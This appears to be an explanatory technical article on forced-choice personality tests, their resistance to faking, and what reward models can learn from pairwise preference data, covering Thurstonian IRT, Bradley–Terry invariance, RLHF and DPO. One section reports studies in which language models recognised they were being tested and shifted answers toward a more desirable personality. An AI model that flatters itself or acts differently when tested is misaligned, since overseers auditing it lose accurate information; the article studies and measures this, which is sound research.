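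In most earlier simulations, researchers had estimated the loadings and the trait correlations from the same answers as the trait levels, so poor estimates of the loadings could have caused the poor scores. Frick and colleagues ruled this out by giving the model the true values. The scores from same-keyed questionnaires were still partly ipsative, because the loadings were too similar. To illustrate this, they simulated two people with the same differences between traits but different totals. On every one of the 60 pairs in a same-keyed questionnaire, the two people's chances of choosing a given statement differed by less than ten percentage points.

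A test developer might not notice the problem, because in practice developers estimate reliability from the model. For five traits with the same keying, this estimate was 0.79, while the true reliability was 0.67.

Ratings were the most accurate format partly because they record more information. Rating three statements on five-point scales involves 12 category boundaries, while a forced-choice block of three statements involves three comparisons. But the simulated raters didn't tend to agree with everything, avoid extreme ratings or fake their answers, so the 0.95 for ratings is probably higher than it would be with real people.

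The strong loadings also favoured forced choice. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019) reported that same-keyed blocks gave highly accurate, non-ipsative scores on questionnaires with 30 traits, but they too simulated loadings between 0.65 and 0.95. Schulte and colleagues later compared loadings this strong with those typical of the NEO-PI-R, which average about 0.5. With strong loadings, Thurstonian IRT reached a reliability of 0.80 if the blocks had mixed keying or the questionnaire measured at least ten traits. With the weaker loadings, reliability fell below 0.80.

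In the most favourable of the realistic same-keyed conditions, with 30 traits and 1,000 respondents, the typical error was 0.46 standard deviations, so an exactly average person could receive a score anywhere from about the 18th to the 82nd percentile. This range is narrower than the 10th to 90th percentile range for classical scores, but still too wide for decisions about individuals. Thurstonian IRT was at least as accurate as classical scoring in most conditions, but its reliability was never more than 0.1 higher.

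Schulte and colleagues also checked how well the model recovered each person's average across all traits. When the traits were uncorrelated and all statements were keyed in the same direction, true and estimated averages correlated only weakly, and adding traits did not help. With realistic correlations between traits, the correlation between true and estimated averages rose with the number of traits, but it did not exceed 0.85 even with strong loadings and 30 traits. They conclude that most of the information about level came from the correlations between traits, and much less from differences in loadings.

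### Predicting job performance and other outcomes

More accurate scores should predict real outcomes better, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures* (Fisher, Robie and colleagues, 2019) reports the worst result for Thurstonian IRT. The study covered 613 employees in 11 groups of marketing and sales staff, who had taken a commercial test that measured ten traits with 20 blocks of three statements. For each job, experts chose the relevant traits, and the researchers correlated employees' combined scores on those traits with job performance, measured by sales figures or supervisors' assessments.

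Totals from classical scoring correlated with performance at 0.25 on average, and totals from Thurstonian IRT at 0.00, although the researchers had fitted the IRT model to the answers of about 12,000 other people. Correcting for imperfect measures of performance and for the narrower range of scores among people who already have the job raised the classical average to 0.38 and left the IRT average at 0.00. Some groups were very small, but excluding those with fewer than 30 people made little difference.

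All the blocks in this test had the same keying, so the answers provided little information about trait levels for the model to use. This can't fully explain the result, because the answers still showed how each person's traits compared with each other, which was enough for the classical scores to predict performance. Fisher and colleagues suggest that relative strengths may matter more than overall level in these jobs. They also note that the model's scores for the chosen traits tended to correlate positively, so each trait added less to the total. But single traits also predicted performance less well under the model on average, and the reason remains unclear.

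The model did better in other comparisons. Fisher and colleagues cite an earlier study of 219 call-centre operators in which Thurstonian IRT scores predicted bonuses slightly better than classical scores, with correlations 0.09 higher on average. They also cite a study of 417 students in which the model predicted outcomes outside work no better than classical scoring.

Frick and colleagues tested whether forced choice has an advantage over absolute judgments when both formats have the same number of binary outcomes. They expected that weighing statements against each other would make people describe themselves more precisely. About 1,000 people answered the same 60 statements in forced-choice blocks of three and as true-or-false questions, at least two weeks apart. Both formats predicted facts such as marriage and number of Facebook friends about equally well. The true-or-false answers correlated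 more strongly with questionnaires on depression, life satisfaction and quality of life. Agreeableness, for instance, correlated with depression at −0.41 in the true-or-false format and −0.08 in forced choice.

Those other questionnaires used rating scales, so habits such as agreeing with most statements may have inflated the correlations for true-or-false answers. The forced-choice version was also poorly designed for measuring trait levels, because only eight of its 60 pairs had opposite keying once the researchers defined all five traits so that a high score was desirable.

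### Pairing strong statements with weak ones

Opposite keying makes a test easy to fake, so researchers have looked for ways to get information about trait levels from pairs in which both statements sound good.

A developer can make the loadings as different as possible. In the extreme case, the developer pairs a strong carefulness statement with a neutral one with a loading of zero on every trait in the test. The neutral statement then acts as a fixed threshold, and the choice comes close to a yes-or-no rating of the carefulness statement. This is why the pair with loadings of 0.8 and 0 separates Dora from Emil fairly well.

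Bürkner calculated how well less extreme differences between loadings work in tests with 90 pairs, assuming researchers could observe the exact differences in utility. When the loadings within a pair differed by 0.3, same-keyed tests were only slightly less reliable than tests with mixed keying. When they differed by 0.1, reliability tended to be unsatisfactory, especially with five traits or fewer. In those tests, the errors were largest for people whose traits were high or low overall.

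Neutral statements have drawbacks too. The developer has to find statements unrelated to every trait in the test that sound just as attractive as the others. People's reactions to them will also depend on something, perhaps a trait the test doesn't measure, which the model treats as noise. Bürkner therefore warns against relying too much on very large differences in loadings, even though they are statistically optimal.

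Rearranging existing statements may not be enough either. Schulte and colleagues simulated questionnaires in which respondents ranked statements in blocks of three. In some of them, they grouped the statements to maximise the differences in loadings, but saw no improvement. A format that records more about each comparison has produced better results.

### Recording the strength of a preference

In a graded comparison, respondents also say how strongly they prefer one statement to the other, for example on a five-point scale from "much more like the first" to "much more like the second". The model adds boundaries that divide the difference in utility into categories, just as a rating scale divides the utility of a single item.

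Bürkner estimates that an ordinary choice between two statements retains about 13% of the information in the exact difference in utility. A graded answer retains about 65% with five categories and about 85% with ten. These estimates assume many lopsided pairs, in which nearly everyone prefers the same statement. By the formula for a single choice, an answer retains 64% of the information when both statements are equally likely to be chosen, but only 13% when one has a 98% chance. Grading therefore helps most when one statement is much more popular than the other, because people who prefer the same statement can still differ in how strongly they prefer it.

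But graded answers can't provide information about trait levels if the pair has none. If both loadings are 0.8, the difference in utility depends only on the difference between the traits, however finely the respondent reports it, so Dora and Emil would give the same graded answers on average. Bürkner found that scores from same-keyed tests remained partly ipsative even with perfect knowledge of the differences in utility.

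In *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025) simulated 960 conditions with graded comparisons. Scores had good reliability and were hardly ipsative when half of the pairs were opposite-keyed, or when all pairs were same-keyed and an algorithm had chosen the combination of loadings. Without that optimisation, same-keyed tests and tests with 20% opposite-keyed pairs were less reliable and showed signs of ipsativity. More response categories generally improved the scores.

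Results from real respondents also favour grading. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024) compares forced-choice and rating versions of a questionnaire with two, four or five response options. Both formats had similarly good reliability with four or five options, but the ratings were more reliable with two. Grading brings back one weakness of ratings, since some people favour the ends of any scale. This tendency was moderate with four options and weak with five.

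A graded test that uses only same-keyed pairs still has to meet demanding conditions to be reliable. Bürkner estimates that reliability exceeds 0.80 with 90 pairs, five response categories and ten traits, some of which correlate negatively. The loadings must also average 0.8 and differ by 0.2 within each pair. Few existing questionnaires are likely to meet these conditions, since the loadings in the NEO-PI-R average about 0.5.

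### Adding a few ratings

Another remedy is to include some ratings in the test. Suppose Dora and Emil answer "true" or "false" to a carefulness statement with a loading of 0.8, and an average person is equally likely to say either. Dora has a 91% chance of saying "true", and Emil has a 9% chance. Comparisons can then extend this information to other traits. If ratings show that Dora's carefulness is high, and comparisons show that she is as calm as she is careful, her calmness must be high too.

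In *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, Xiao, Liu and Li (2017) simulated tests that combined pairs of statements with five-point ratings of other statements. They fitted one model to both kinds of answer, with 2,000 respondents in each simulation. The table shows score reliability for tests with ten questions per trait. The percentages are shares of all questions, and the remaining questions are same-keyed pairs.

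| Test | No ratings | 20% ratings | 40% ratings | 60% ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 traits, no opposite-keyed pairs | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 traits, 20% opposite-keyed pairs | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 5 traits, no opposite-keyed pairs | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 5 traits, 20% opposite-keyed pairs | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In the test with two traits and no opposite-keyed pairs, 20% is only four ratings, two for each trait. These four ratings more than doubled the reliability, to 0.62, which is still too low for decisions about individuals. Ratings helped less when the test measured five traits or already included opposite-keyed pairs.

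Ratings also made the model easier to fit. For tests with two traits and no ratings, Xiao and colleagues had to give the model the true loading of one statement per trait, which a developer would not normally know. Even then, the software failed to find a solution in 17% of the simulations of the shortest same-keyed test. With 20% ratings, they did not have to supply any true loadings, and the failure rate fell to 6%.

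Applicants can exaggerate in ratings, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using as few ratings as possible and choosing statements that do not sound especially desirable. In their simulations, where respondents answered honestly, reliability rose with every increase in the share of ratings. Accuracy alone would therefore favour more ratings, but the comparisons are worth keeping because real applicants may not be honest.

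## Why forced choice resists faking, and what that costs

Ratings work well when people are honest, but job applicants have a reason to exaggerate. On a rating scale, an applicant can agree strongly with "I am careful over detail", "I enjoy working with others" and every other statement an employer might like. Forced choice prevents this by making the applicant choose one statement over another. If both sound equally good, the applicant may as well answer honestly.

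We can add this to the model of utilities. Let s be how desirable a statement sounds, and w how much the respondent wants to look good, which is zero for an honest person. If this wish raises the utility of each statement by w × s, the difference between two utilities becomes

u₁ − u₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) + (λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂) + w(s₁ − s₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

When the two statements are equally desirable, s₁ − s₂ is zero, so the wish to look good doesn't affect the choice, however strong it is. A rating involves only one statement, so all of w × s remains in the rating.

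Forced choice loses this protection when one statement in a pair sounds clearly more desirable than the other. Emil, who is below average on both carefulness and calmness, has a 3% chance of honestly picking the carefulness statement over "I lose my temper easily". Suppose the carefulness statement sounds two units more desirable and Emil's w is 1.6. The numerator in the formula for his choice rises from −1.6 to −1.6 + 1.6 × 2 = 1.6. He now has a 97% chance of picking the carefulness statement, the same as Dora when she answers honestly.

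Bürkner's *Measuring Personality in High-Stakes Situations* illustrates the difference with an applicant for a sales job. The applicant first chooses between "outgoing, sociable" and "relaxed, handles stress well", and could reasonably pick either. The applicant then chooses between "outgoing, sociable" and "tends to be lazy". Nearly every applicant will pick "outgoing, sociable", so the answer reveals almost nothing about them. Even the first pair may not be perfectly balanced, since an applicant could guess that a sales manager cares more about sociability.

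### Matching statements for desirability

Developers usually match statements by asking people to rate how desirable each one sounds. Some instead use average agreement with each statement, assuming that people agree more with desirable statements. Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, object that agreement also depends on how common the described behaviour is.

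Desirability also varies with the situation. Wetzel and colleagues cite a study in which people faked different profiles when they imagined applying to be a manager or a nurse. In another study they cite, researchers built versions of a test from different desirability ratings, then asked people to fake an application to the police. Scores rose most on the version based on general desirability. Versions based on ratings for job applicants in general, or for estate agents, resisted faking about as well as the version for police officers. Raters should therefore have a job application in mind, but it may not matter which job.

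Two statements that people rate as equally desirable when judging each separately may seem unequal side by side. People also disagree about what is desirable, so a pair that is balanced on average may contain one statement that looks clearly better to a particular applicant. *When perceptions of social desirability differ* (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026) discusses this disagreement.

### A randomised test of matching

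Wetzel and colleagues measured the effect of matching by randomly assigning 1,867 people in Germany to one of three versions of a questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. In the matched version, people ranked the statements in 20 blocks of three, and the statements in each block were about equally desirable. Some blocks contained only unflattering statements, such as "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself". The mixed version changed only one statement in each of seven blocks, replacing it with a desirable one. For example, "I warm up to others quickly" replaced "I am a loner". The third group rated the statements one at a time.

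Everyone answered honestly first, then again as if applying for a master's programme in psychology, with instructions that described the ideal candidate in detail. The researchers scored both forced-choice versions with Thurstonian IRT and the ratings with a comparable model. The table shows what psychologists call score inflation, which is how far scores moved in the desirable direction, in standard deviations.

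| Trait | Forced choice, matched | Forced choice, mixed | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| Extraversion | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | −0.09 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1.06 |

Matched forced choice reduced score inflation by about two-thirds compared with ratings. Replacing seven of the 60 statements with more desirable ones undid nearly half of that benefit. These figures measure inflation relative to the spread of the faked scores. The advantage of forced choice is larger when inflation is measured relative to the spread of the honest scores. Conscientiousness rose by 0.47 times that spread in the matched version and 2.32 times in the ratings.

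Even a perfect faker has much less to gain from matched forced choice than from ratings. To check whether participants were simply bad at faking the forced-choice versions, Wetzel and colleagues asked experts to fill in the questionnaires exactly as the ideal candidate would. The experts' answers would raise the average conscientiousness score by 3.06 standard deviations on the ratings, but by only 0.74 on the matched version.

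### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Reviews that pool many studies have found that people can fake forced-choice tests, but their estimates of how much differ. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, compared scores from low-stakes and high-stakes situations and found overall inflation of only 0.06 standard deviations. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, found inflation of 0.41 standard deviations on forced-choice tests and 0.75 on rating versions. They included only studies with matching versions of a test in both formats, so that differences between studies could not distort the comparison.

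One reason for the gap is that most of the people in Cao and Drasgow's data, more than 120,000, came from a single study of an army selection test. The study's supposedly honest group took the test alongside other tests that counted towards selection, and nobody told them that this one was only for research. Many of them may also have been trying to look good, in which case comparing them with applicants would show little inflation even if the test was easy to fake.

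The kind of faking also matters, because real applicants usually exaggerate less than people whom researchers tell to fake. Cao and Drasgow included both real and simulated applications. *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons* (Schulte, Kaup and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of personality questionnaires in which scores rose by 0.73 when people were told to fake and by 0.30 when they had a real incentive, such as money or a job.

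Averaging across traits can also hide faking. On a fully ipsative test, a higher score on one trait must lower the scores on others. A 2021 meta-analysis of 82 samples included experiments where the same people answered an ipsative test honestly and then faked it. When they faked, their conscientiousness scores rose by 1.08 and their extraversion scores by 0.87, while their agreeableness scores fell by 0.49. An employer looking for conscientious staff would be badly misled, even though the average change across all traits would be much smaller. Speer and colleagues accordingly found more inflation, 0.61, on the traits that were desirable in the situation. For ratings, inflation on such traits was 0.99.

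The 2021 analysis concludes that quasi-ipsative tests, whose totals can vary somewhat between people, resist faking better than fully ipsative ones. But its results for conscientiousness depend heavily on how researchers studied faking. The table gives score inflation corrected for measurement error.

| Comparison | Ipsative tests | Quasi-ipsative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, honest and then faking | 1.27 | 0.49 |
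| Different people, honest or faking | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Real job applicants | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The advantage of quasi-ipsative tests over ipsative ones is doubtful. They did better only in the first kind of study, where the ipsative figure comes from just 366 people, and worse in the other two. Chawota and colleagues also found that faking raised average scores less on more ipsative tests.

### Lower inflation does not mean honest rankings

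Inflation is the right measure for an employer who accepts everyone above a fixed score. But many employers take the best few applicants, and they need the faked scores to preserve the honest order. Suppose each person's faked score is their honest score plus some exaggeration that is unrelated to it. If honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the exaggeration has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between honest and faked scores is

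r = 1/√(1 + σ²).

The average amount of exaggeration does not appear in the formula. If everyone adds exactly 2 points, inflation is large but the correlation is still 1. If people add only 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, inflation is modest but the correlation falls to 0.55.

Schulte, Kaup and colleagues measured both inflation and this correlation. Of their 573 participants, 290 rated 42 statements about themselves, and 283 made 119 graded comparisons between the same statements. Both groups first answered honestly, then read an advertisement for a project manager and answered again to maximise their chances of getting the job. The four participants who did best as applicants won €50 each. The table gives inflation as a multiple of the spread of the honest scores.

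| Trait | Inflation, ratings | Inflation, graded comparisons | Honest–faked correlation, ratings | Honest–faked correlation, graded comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 2.67 | 2.15 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 2.00 | 1.51 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.97 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.11 | 2.04 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Graded comparisons reduced inflation on three of the four traits, but on those traits the faked comparison scores reflected people's honest scores even less than the faked ratings did. An employer who hired the top scorers would have learned almost nothing about their emotional stability from either format.

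Measurement error doesn't explain this, because the graded comparisons had reliabilities of at least 0.90. A likelier explanation is that the faked answers mostly measured how closely people imitated the ideal applicant. The faked scores for the four traits correlated with each other at 0.59 to 0.82 in the graded comparisons, compared with 0.16 to 0.73 in the ratings.

The questionnaire's developers had not matched the pairs for desirability, so it was not designed to resist faking. The more the two statements in a pair differed in desirability, the more people shifted their answers, and the correlation was almost perfect. Schulte, Kaup and colleagues also rescored the 50 best-matched pairs and reached much the same conclusions. But the two statements in those pairs could still differ by up to 1.17 points on a seven-point desirability scale, and people had answered them alongside pairs that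 were easy to fake.

Careful matching did not solve the problem for Wetzel and colleagues either. Honest and faked scores correlated at 0.13 to 0.36 in their matched version and 0.19 to 0.31 in the ratings. They also checked how well the scores predicted 20 facts about people's lives, such as how many parties they attended and how often they smoked. Where experts expected a link, honest scores correlated with these facts at about 0.2 on average. Under faking, that average fell to about 0.1 in all three versions, no higher than where the experts had not expected a link.

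Such experiments are a severe test because everyone is told to fake and so has little reason to reveal their own personality. The wider evidence is more favourable. Speer and colleagues found that faked forced-choice scores predicted outcomes better than faked ratings, although the two formats predicted about equally well overall. Forced choice reliably lowers score inflation, but it is less certain whether it helps an employer rank applicants.

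### Do both formats carry the same information?

Bäckström and Björklund (2024), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, argue that forced choice can't remove social desirability at all. In their simulations, forced-choice and Likert items (statements with rating scales) gave increasingly similar information about traits when the questionnaire was long and the forced-choice blocks mixed positive and negative keying. They reason that if forced choice recovers everything that ratings do, it must also recover people's tendency to give desirable answers.

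The equation for the difference in utilities shows why this is plausible. Someone who is high on every desirable trait prefers good statements to bad ones, and so does someone who just wants to look good. Ordinary pairs with opposite keying, such as carefulness paired with a bad temper, therefore measure both a person's overall level on these traits and their wish to look good. Pairs with the same keying and equal desirability mostly cancel both.

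Pairs with opposite keying but equal desirability are an exception. In such a pair, λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂ still depends on the person's level, while w(s₁ − s₂) is zero. The answers could then show how high someone's traits are without showing how much they want to impress. So Bäckström and Björklund's conclusion requires the statements to differ in desirability as well as in keying, though statements with opposite keying normally do.

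The experiments fit this reading. The questionnaire that Schulte, Kaup and colleagues used was long and unmatched, and had 48 pairs with opposite keying. It meets both conditions of the argument, and people faked it heavily. The matched questionnaire that Wetzel and colleagues used had only 20 blocks, and its scores rose much less than the ratings did. At least for short, well-matched questionnaires, the two formats clearly don't respond to faking the same way.

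Bäckström and Björklund propose rewording statements so that they sound neither good nor bad. For example, a developer might replace "I lose my temper easily" with "People can tell when something annoys me". This should reduce faking in either format, because w × s is small when s is close to zero. It would also make oppositely keyed statements easier to match.

### Bürkner's paradox

Forced-choice tests usually need pairs of oppositely keyed statements to recover people's trait levels. In high-stakes situations, this creates what Bürkner describes as a paradox of comparative judgments. If a developer includes such pairs, applicants are likely to pick the more desirable statement, which reveals nothing about their traits. If the developer leaves them out, the answers contain too little information about trait levels. Either way, the scores are too inaccurate for decisions about individuals.

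Bürkner sees two possible solutions. One is to make same-keyed tests more informative, for example with unequal loadings and graded answers. The other is to find oppositely keyed statements that sound equally desirable.

Wetzel and colleagues believe the second way is feasible, since all but one of their matched blocks combined positive and negative keying. One block contained "I tend to be very particular about things", "I stay in the background" and "I have a vivid imagination". The second statement indicates low extraversion, yet 33% of people ranked it first. They were answering honestly, however, so this doesn't show what applicants would do.

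The count of mixed blocks also depends on how researchers name the traits. Another block contained "I am not interested in other people's problems", "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself". The first two statements indicate low agreeableness and low extraversion, while the third indicates high neuroticism, so the block counts as mixed. But neuroticism is the opposite of emotional stability, and if we score that instead, all three statements are negatively keyed. The block can show which of three desirable traits a person lacks most, but not whether the person is low on all of them.

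An online experiment tested how far developers can compromise between the two requirements. Researchers arranged the same 60 statements into four forced-choice questionnaires, each with 20 blocks of three. Each of 2,147 people answered one of these questionnaires and a rating version honestly, and 1,177 of them answered again three months later as if applying for their dream job. The table shows the average desirability gap within blocks on a five-point scale, and the inflation and agreement with honest ratings after correction for measurement error. The last column gives the average share of variation that the honest scores explained in 16 outcomes, such as job satisfaction and wages.

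| Version | Blocks with mixed keying | Desirability gap | Inflation | Correlation with ratings | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 11.7% |
| Forced choice 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 12.3% |
| Forced choice 3 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 12.9% |
| Forced choice 4 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 16.7% |
| Ratings | – | – | 0.47 | – | 18.1% |

The best-matched version was the hardest to fake but agreed least with the ratings. It also preserved people's rank order somewhat better than the ratings did, with an average correlation of 0.81 between honest and faked scores, compared with 0.72 for the ratings. The worst-matched version had more inflation than the ratings, so poorly matched forced choice can be worse than ratings.

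Versions 2 and 3 are reasonable compromises. Their scores agreed closely with the ratings, and their inflation was lower, but only by about 0.1. The ratings explained more of the variation in outcomes, but this advantage came from outcomes that people also reported on rating scales. For more objective outcomes, such as education and wages, the ratings explained 8.5% of the variation and the four forced-choice versions between 7.2% and 9.9%.

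### Socially desirable answers from language models

Researchers also give personality questionnaires to language models, to compare their behaviour or to check whether a model keeps to an assigned character. Like people, models can favour answers that make them look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) cites earlier work in which models recognised that they were taking a test and shifted their answers towards a more desirable personality. A questionnaire score describes how a model answers under particular instructions, and does not show that the model has a personality like a person's.

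Okada and colleagues tested whether matched forced choice reduces this tendency. They created 50 fictional people with known levels on the Big Five and described each one using adjectives with qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then answered questionnaires as each person. The researchers instructed the models either to answer as honestly as possible or to make a really good impression.

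To match the statements on desirability, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each one 30 times on a nine-point scale. As a check, both models also rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs from a pool of 98 statements. The largest difference in desirability within a pair was 0.18 points, a much closer match than in the experiments with people. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another was "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties". The models compared the statements in each pair on a seven-point scale, and separately rated the same 60 statements one at a time.

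Nine models and five traits gave 45 possible shifts between honest and flattering answers. All 45 were statistically significant and in the desirable direction on the ratings, but only four were significant on the matched comparisons. Okada and colleagues measured each shift as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across the fictional people. Most models' overall shifts were above 0.5 on the ratings and below 0.5 on the comparisons. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the human experiments, because a small change counts as a large shift if it is nearly the same for every fictional person.

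The comparisons recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than the ratings did. When the models answered honestly, the correlation between assigned and estimated levels stayed above 0.5 for most models with comparisons, but it was often higher with ratings. Part of this gap may be because each model gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend ratings when a model is unlikely to give flattering answers about itself, and matched comparisons when it might, as in a safety audit.

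The keying of the pairs suggests another drawback. Twelve of the 30 pairs officially have opposite keying, but all 12 involve neuroticism, such as "Often feel blue" against "Don't put my mind on the task at hand". If we score emotional stability instead, both items in every pair are keyed in the same direction. The questionnaire is therefore poor at measuring a rise in all the desirable traits at once, which is the change that an attempt to look good should produce. A model could move from a mediocre character to an excellent one and give nearly the same answers, as long as the differences between its traits stayed the same.

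The small shifts are therefore weaker evidence of honest answers than they appear. The models may have been unable to find a flattering answer, or they may have presented a better character that the questionnaire did not detect.

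## What a reward model can learn from comparisons alone

Questionnaire designers can recover a person's level on a trait by pairing statements with opposite keying or by adding a few ratings. Ordinary preference data contain no ratings, and they have no opposite keying, since a higher utility always means a better answer. Labellers also compare only answers to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore learn from these data how the answers to a prompt differ in quality, but not how good they are overall.

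### Why the level of each prompt cancels

Let r(x, y) be the score that a reward model gives to answer y to prompt x. Now pick any number c(x) for each prompt and define new scores, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new scores give answer A the following chance of beating answer B:

P′(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp[r(x, B) + c(x) − r(x, A) − c(x)]) = P(A beats B).

The number c(x) cancels however large it is, and it can be different for every prompt. Any possible dataset is equally probable under both sets of scores, so no amount of data could be evidence for one over the other. The proof also works for Thurstone's model, and for models that learn a separate variance for each answer, because the probabilities still depend on the scores only through their difference.

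In the earlier example, the stain answers had utilities of +3 and +2, and the ibuprofen answers had −2 and −3. Subtracting 5 from the first pair and adding 5 to the second swaps the two pairs' utilities. The new reward model scores the two dangerous ibuprofen answers far above the two helpful stain answers, yet it fits the comparisons equally well, because the better answer in each pair still has a 73% chance of winning.

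The differences within a prompt are identified. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log[P/(1 − P)],

so if unlimited comparisons show that A wins 73% of the time, A's score must be 1 point higher. This number depends on the assumed noise. Under Thurstone's normal curve, the same win rate puts A 0.61 standard deviations above B, measured by the noise in the difference.

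Labellers don't have to compare every pair. If A is 1 point above B and B is 2 points above C, then A is 3 points above C. But if no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, each group has its own undetermined constant. Answers to different prompts always fall into separate groups, so every prompt has its own c(x).

### Where a network's levels come from

A trained reward model still outputs a definite number for every answer. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h(x, y), and a small final layer converts the list into a score:

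r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so the loss does not depend on it. The loss also pushes the chosen answer's score up exactly as strongly as it pushes the rejected answer's down. If a model stored a separate score for every answer, ordinary gradient descent would leave each prompt's average score unchanged.

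In a neural network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on comparisons also changes the overall level of scores for each prompt, but only as a side effect. Suppose labellers prefer answers with safety warnings on many prompts. The network may learn to score warnings highly in general and give both ibuprofen answers a low score because neither has one, in which case the level would be informative. But a feature that all answers to a prompt share, such as its topic, cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the comparisons don't determine its weight in the final layer. A network could score all medical answers highly just because of its random starting weights. Whether its levels track quality depends on how it generalises, and more comparisons of the same kind need not improve this.

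Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's numbers small, can also set the level. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that compares a coding agent's attempts at the same task and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The method penalises large squared scores and re-centres the scores after each step, since the later reward calculation uses only their relative values. Re-centring our example around zero gives +0.5 and −0.5 for the stain answers, and the same for the ibuprofen answers. This makes the scores uniquely determined but adds no information about quality.

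### Why the best policy stays the same

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result, as is the case when training a policy on a fixed set of prompts.

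A policy's expected reward is the average score of its answers across the prompts. Adding c(x) to the scores changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average of c(x) across the prompts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even if the network is too small to represent the best policy.

The objective in RLHF also includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy π₀. The penalty doesn't involve the scores, so the argument still holds, and the exact solution shows where c(x) goes. For one prompt, the objective is

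J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now define the policy

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π\*(y | x)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π is from π\*. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). This factor cancels in π\*, so the best policy stays the same and only the highest achievable value of the objective rises, by c(x).

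Suppose the starting policy gives each of the two ibuprofen answers half the time. With β = 1, the best policy gives the low-dose answer 73% of the time, whatever c(x) is. With β = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time, even though the answer is wrong, because it is the better of the two. Improving on this would require data in which a correct answer beats both.

DPO relies on this result. Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions into classes whose members differ only by a function of the prompt and therefore imply the same preferences. They prove that, under mild assumptions, each class has a member of the form β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. DPO can therefore search for the policy directly without ruling out any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

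Because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, DPO selects one particular member of the class. In our example, with β = 1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the better answer to either prompt gets an implicit reward of 0.38 and the worse one gets −0.62. These rewards are the same for both prompts, even though one prompt has good answers and the other has bad ones.

The level of the scores can still affect how smoothly reinforcement learning runs. Training makes each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its score. If every answer to a prompt scores about 1,000, each one produces a large update, and the updates cancel only over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues note that this can make learning unstable. Some earlier projects dealt with this by subtracting the score of a human-written answer, which doesn't change the best policy.

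A more serious limit is that the result assumes we know the differences between all the answers a policy might give. DPO compares two answers at a time, and its loss depends only on how their probabilities change relative to each other. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less probable and a third answer that no labeller has seen becomes more probable. Researchers call the drop in both probabilities likelihood displacement.

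### Training on good pairs and on bad pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, ran a small experiment on whether the absolute quality of training pairs matters in practice. They selected 2,000 pairs with high ratings and 2,000 with low ratings from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by language models. The chosen and rejected answers in each pair had identical ratings.

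The researchers used DPO to train two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on each set. Other developers had already fine-tuned both models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 then judged the models' answers to 805 questions against GPT-4-Turbo's. The table shows how often each model won. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

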